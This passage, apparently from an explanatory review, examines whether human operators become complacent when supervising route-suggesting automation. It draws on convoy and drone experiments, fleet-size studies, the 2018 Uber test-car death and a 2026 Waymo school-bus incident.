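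Each commander completed one scenario with the cues and one without, and the order varied. Twice in each scenario, the researchers interrupted the commanders with another task, then had them return to make a decision about the convoy. Sometimes only one action was possible, and sometimes they had several options, such as stopping the convoy or sending it along a route that the drones had already cleared.

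Commanders performed significantly better with the cues. In interviews, they described the cues as unobtrusive, and 88% had not noticed them. The cues may have directed the commanders' attention without their remembering it. Some cues also contained new information, such as a message that the enemy had destroyed a drone, so part of the benefit may have come from that information rather than from better-timed attention.

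Commanders who looked at critical areas longer and more often tended to perform worse, perhaps because they were having trouble understanding what they saw. A system that simply tried to make operators look at the map more could therefore hurt performance.

The extra demand on the commanders seems to have been small, but the researchers had to calibrate the eye tracker before each trial, and they excluded two people's results with the cues because the calibration failed. The commanders could change the convoy's route, but no agent suggested routes to them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether such cues help people reject wrong suggestions, or whether they help people distinguish wrong suggestions from correct ones.

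The method is also difficult to use with RoboLeader because it relies on software that can recognise a critical event, as the software in the drone experiment could. If RoboLeader could recognise from command's message that the road was clear, it could withdraw the detour itself.

A simpler cue might avoid this problem. When RoboLeader suggests a detour around sector C9, the display could highlight any message about that sector that the operator hasn't looked at. The message might be an all-clear that makes the detour unnecessary or an accident report that supports it, so the cue would not favour either decision. It could help an operator like Adams, who never saw the all-clear, but not one like Brook, who read it and placed the sector in the wrong part of the map.

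## Rare errors, long shifts and larger fleets

A third of the agent's suggestions were wrong in the convoy experiments, and between 10% and 35% were wrong in the Western Australian vehicle experiments. An agent in everyday use would probably have to be far more reliable, and its operators might work longer shifts with more vehicles. Results from short sessions with an error-prone agent may not apply to those conditions.

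### When wrong suggestions are rare

Researchers make the agent err often because they need enough errors to count. If an agent were wrong once in 500 suggestions, a convoy participant would have to handle about 3,000 suggestions to see six wrong ones. At six suggestions per half-hour mission, that would take 250 hours. Giving 100 people one wrong suggestion each would be more practical but not very precise. If 30 of them accepted it, the true acceptance rate could be from about 20% to 40%.

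Operators of a reliable agent also have little experience of its mistakes. With an error rate of one in 500, 37% of operators would receive 500 suggestions without a wrong one. Some equipment has to be far more reliable. Hobbs and Li put the required rate of catastrophic faults in civil aircraft electronics at around one in a billion.

*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) came closer to these conditions. In two experiments, people watched a simulated aviation display for failures while doing a flying task by hand. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, and with highly reliable systems their monitoring kept getting worse as they gained experience. In the second experiment, the automation failed only once in three sessions.

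Parasuraman and Manzey's feedback loop predicts this decline, whereas Bagheri and Jamieson found improvement over time. But Bailey's participants had to notice failures on a display, without a suggestion to prompt them.

People miss rare events even without automation. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) found that observers often miss rare hazards in road scenes, as earlier studies had found for weapons in bags and abnormalities in medical images. An experiment in which the agent rarely makes wrong suggestions would therefore need a comparison group that looks for equally rare problems without an agent. Otherwise, ordinary difficulty with rare events could be mistaken for complacency.

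Accepting more suggestions can also be the right response to a more reliable agent. In the first convoy experiment, people who saw reasons rejected 81% of wrong suggestions and 9% of right ones. At the same rates, with an agent that was wrong once in 500 suggestions, they would reject about 56 right suggestions for every wrong one they rejected.

When the agent is rarely wrong, a suggestion can still be probably right despite strong evidence against it. In an earlier example, an all-clear message raised the probability that a detour was needless from one in three to 95%. This multiplied the odds by 38, from 1:2 to 19:1. If the agent were wrong once in 500 suggestions, the odds would start at 1:499, and an equally informative message would raise them only to 38:499, or a probability of about 7%.

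An operator like Cole, who read the all-clear and followed the agent anyway, could then be making a sensible choice, unless the operator knows that the agent hasn't received the message. In that case, the agent's good record is weak evidence that this particular suggestion is right.

### What 2.8 hours of checking buys

If a hypothetical agent makes one wrong suggestion in 500 and its operator takes 20 seconds to check each suggestion, the operator does about 2.8 hours of checking per error on average (500 × 20 = 10,000 seconds).

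Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an error costs. Suppose the operator's time is worth $60 an hour, so one check costs 33 cents and 2.8 hours of checking cost $167, and suppose a check always reveals any mistake.

| Cost of following a wrong suggestion | Average loss per unchecked suggestion | Cost of a check | Worth checking them all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 (a short delay) | $0.06 | $0.33 | No |
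| $1,000 (a missed delivery) | $2 | $0.33 | Yes |
| $10 million (a fatal accident) | $20,000 | $0.33 | Yes |

Checking breaks even when an error would cost $167. An operator could sensibly save time by never checking for short delays, but would be complacent to skip checks that could prevent a fatal accident, even after years without an error.

If checks caught only half of the mistakes, the break-even point would double to $333. The hourly wage also understates the cost of checking when the operator has something urgent to do, because they could miss a threat during those 20 seconds.

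Operators can spend less time checking by being selective. For example, if one tenth of the agent's suggestions concern areas that command has recently reported on, and those suggestions contain nine tenths of its mistakes, checking only them would take about 17 minutes for every 500 suggestions the agent makes, or 19 minutes for each error found. This works only if the mistakes follow a pattern that the operator knows.

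### Two hours with four drones

Long shifts could make complacency worse if tired operators save effort by accepting whatever the software recommends. *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wohleber et al., 2019) tested this prediction with 131 students, who each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The workload was deliberately low, at about two tasks a minute.

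Two of the tasks came with a recommendation that the student had to confirm or change. In the easier one, students counted green diamonds among other symbols on an image. In the harder one, they checked that the software had marked enemy tanks and not friendly ones that looked very similar, then decided whether to authorise a strike. Each task came up about 60 times. The recommendations were right 60% of the time for about half the students and 86.7% for the others.

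Students felt much less engaged after the two hours. On the tank task, those with the less reliable software were fairly accurate for the first 45 minutes, got worse over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. They may have made a final effort because the map showed that the drones had almost finished their routes. With the more reliable software, the decline was smaller and shorter. Accuracy on the counting task held up better, but on both tasks students let more images time out after the first 45 minutes.

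However, students did not become more dependent on the software, which Wohleber and colleagues measured as the share of its recommendations that students confirmed. Students appropriately depended much more on the more reliable software. Dependence on the tank task generally fell over time in both groups, especially with the less reliable software, but showed no clear trend on the counting task. At first, students agreed with the software more often than it was right, and by the end they agreed with it less often than it was right. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that evaluating the software's advice was an extra task, and that tired students ignored the advice to reduce their work.

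The falling rate of agreement doesn't establish that students became less complacent, because it doesn't show which recommendations they rejected. The tank task had only two possible answers, so if agreement and accuracy had fallen by the same number of percentage points, students would have been accepting wrong advice as often as before and rejecting more correct advice. Wohleber and colleagues did not report the two kinds of error separately.

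The experiment also did not test whether fatigue leads people to accept wrong routes, because the software always rerouted the drones correctly and the students had no control over the rerouting.

### More vehicles to watch

A larger fleet gives the operator more suggestions to check, even if the agent is just as reliable. If each vehicle receives one suggestion every five minutes and each check takes 20 seconds, checking them all takes a third of the operator's time with five vehicles and all of it with 15.

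In the 2010 RoboLeader trial, operators had more difficulty with eight robots than with four. The table shows the averages for operators assisted by RoboLeader.

| | Four robots | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found (of 10) | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Bombs found (of 10) | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Situation awareness score | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Perceived workload (0–100) | 61 | 67 |

People without RoboLeader had similar difficulties with eight robots, and their awareness did not differ significantly from that of people who had it. The extra robots therefore explain the drop better than the agent does.

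Chen and colleagues nevertheless reported "significant complacency behavior" among people with RoboLeader, because these people clicked to enlarge the robots' video pictures less often than people without it. This is weak evidence of complacency. People enlarged the pictures to find insurgents and bombs, which RoboLeader did not detect, so fewer clicks don't show that they neglected to check its routes. People with RoboLeader also finished their missions about three minutes sooner, which left less time for clicking, and the number of clicks did not correlate significantly with the number of targets found.

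In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced pilots each supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in separate seven-minute missions, in varying order. The pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional miniature of a city centre, where the drones inspected five buildings automatically. Pilots dealt with problems such as lost GPS signals, and could fly a drone by hand or redraw its route.

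Three times in each mission, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked about the progress of the inspection and the status of the drones. To test comprehension, for example, they asked how many buildings had finished surfaces and why particular drones had stopped.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission: perception | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Mission: comprehension | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
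| Mission: projection | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Drone status: perception | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Drone status: comprehension | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Drone status: projection | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Workload rating (1–10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots' comprehension of the mission fell with each increase in fleet size. Their comprehension of the drones' status fell sharply between 5 and 10 drones and then levelled off. These figures are a rough guide, because there were only six pilots and their scores varied widely. The questions about drone status also became harder as the fleet grew, because larger fleets had more GPS failures to track.

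The drop in points inspected per drone may be less serious than it looks. Fifteen drones inspected about 482 of the 532 points between them, so some may have had little left to do.

With five drones, pilots intervened more and tried to improve the routes, but with 15 they relied more on the automation and concentrated on problems as they arose. One pilot explained, "I don't have a lot of resources to optimize the strategy." Xu and colleagues call the approach pilots took with 15 drones exception-based monitoring.

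Waiting for alerts is a practical way to supervise a large fleet, but supervisors who do this learn only of problems that the system can detect. If a route-planning agent wrongly marks a road as blocked, its needless detour will not trigger an alert.

The scores still don't show that these pilots were complacent, because they may have had too much to check. Xu and colleagues did not test how pilots respond to wrong route suggestions, so the study can't show whether larger fleets make people accept more of them.

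### Watching a car or a drone

The type of vehicle can matter as well as the number. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) at Cranfield University in England compared the demands of monitoring ground and aerial vehicles. Eighteen people watched a simulated automated car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They relied on camera images, a vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were, or both. After each trial, they rated their own situation awareness and workload.

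With camera pictures alone, awareness ratings averaged 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone, and workload ratings averaged 4.7 for the car and 5.4 for the drone. Across all three displays, people reported significantly lower awareness and higher workload with the drone than with the car. The vest improved awareness ratings without significantly changing workload.

The drone's lower awareness score mainly reflects how much harder the drone was to watch, and does not necessarily mean that people knew much less about what was happening around it. The questionnaire adds ratings of understanding and attention, then subtracts ratings of how demanding the situation was. With camera pictures alone, higher demand ratings lowered the drone's score by about 5.6 points, more than the whole difference of 5.3. Lower understanding ratings took off another 2.1 points, while higher attention ratings added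 2.4.

Participants in Wang and colleagues' study monitored one vehicle at a time, with no other task and no route advice. The study therefore provides evidence about the demands of monitoring, but not about complacency or supervising a mixed fleet.

### The 2018 Uber test-car death

A fatal accident provides clearer evidence of poor monitoring because a camera recorded where the operator was looking. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

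The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator. The operator was looking down towards a mobile phone until about a second before the impact. Fortune (2019) reported that the operator had been watching a video.

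The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a test route. According to the NTSB's full report, Uber's procedures required the operator to monitor both the road and the system, with hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because of the phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and not doing enough to prevent automation complacency. Fortune reported that Uber had cut back to one safety driver per test car less than five months before the crash. A second driver might have noticed that the operator had stopped watching the road.

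This case fits the definition of complacency better than most laboratory errors do. Monitoring was the operator's main job, the job did not involve the phone, and the video shows that the operator was not monitoring, so this does not have to be inferred from the crash. It is less clear that trust in the automation was the reason, because people also look at their phones while driving ordinary cars.

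The accident involved one vehicle and no reroute advice. The operator made an error of omission, whereas accepting a wrong detour is an error of commission. The case shows that poor monitoring can be fatal outside the laboratory, but not how often fleet operators approve bad routes.

### Remote supervision of driverless cars

Supervising driverless cars remotely is closer to the convoy operator's job. *Overloaded underloaded or in control* (2025) found that people supervising as few as three automated vehicles tended to micromanage them and take over unnecessarily. According to Coventry University's account of the research, performance stayed steady with five to seven vehicles but dropped considerably with nine. Supervisors took an average of 13 seconds to respond.

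An unnecessary takeover resembles an incorrect rejection, because in both cases the person overrules automation that was working properly. Giving someone fewer vehicles may therefore reduce one kind of error and increase another. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) found that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions in an automated vehicle. This is an improvement only if people still intervene when they should.

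Remote assistance can also reverse the roles in the convoy task, so that the human advises the vehicle. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people handled up to four simultaneous requests for help from automated vehicles. They clearly preferred planning a path for the vehicle to two other ways of guiding it. The comparison covered usability, satisfaction and the number of requests people resolved, but not whether they caught a bad route the software proposed.

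On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. These are preliminary findings from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

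The assistant gave the car wrong information rather than approving a wrong suggestion from it. The preliminary findings don't explain the mistake. The assistant might have looked too briefly or misread the picture, so calling the error complacency would be premature.

Companies that operate driverless cars could provide better evidence, but they disclose little. For his office's 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote assistants help their vehicles, and all seven refused to say.

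Even that number would not measure how often assistants approve bad advice. To measure this, a company would have to record whether the assistant accepted each proposal from the software and whether the proposal was right. None of the studies or investigations of remote supervision described here measured how often people accept wrong routes.

The convoy results may also generalize poorly to route planners built on large language models. All of RoboLeader's scored mistakes were detours that the operator should have refused, and its messages followed a fixed form. A language model could make many kinds of mistake and write a different, convincing explanation for each one. Learning to check for outdated hazard reports would not protect an operator against a route that ignored a weak bridge or the convoy's fuel supply.
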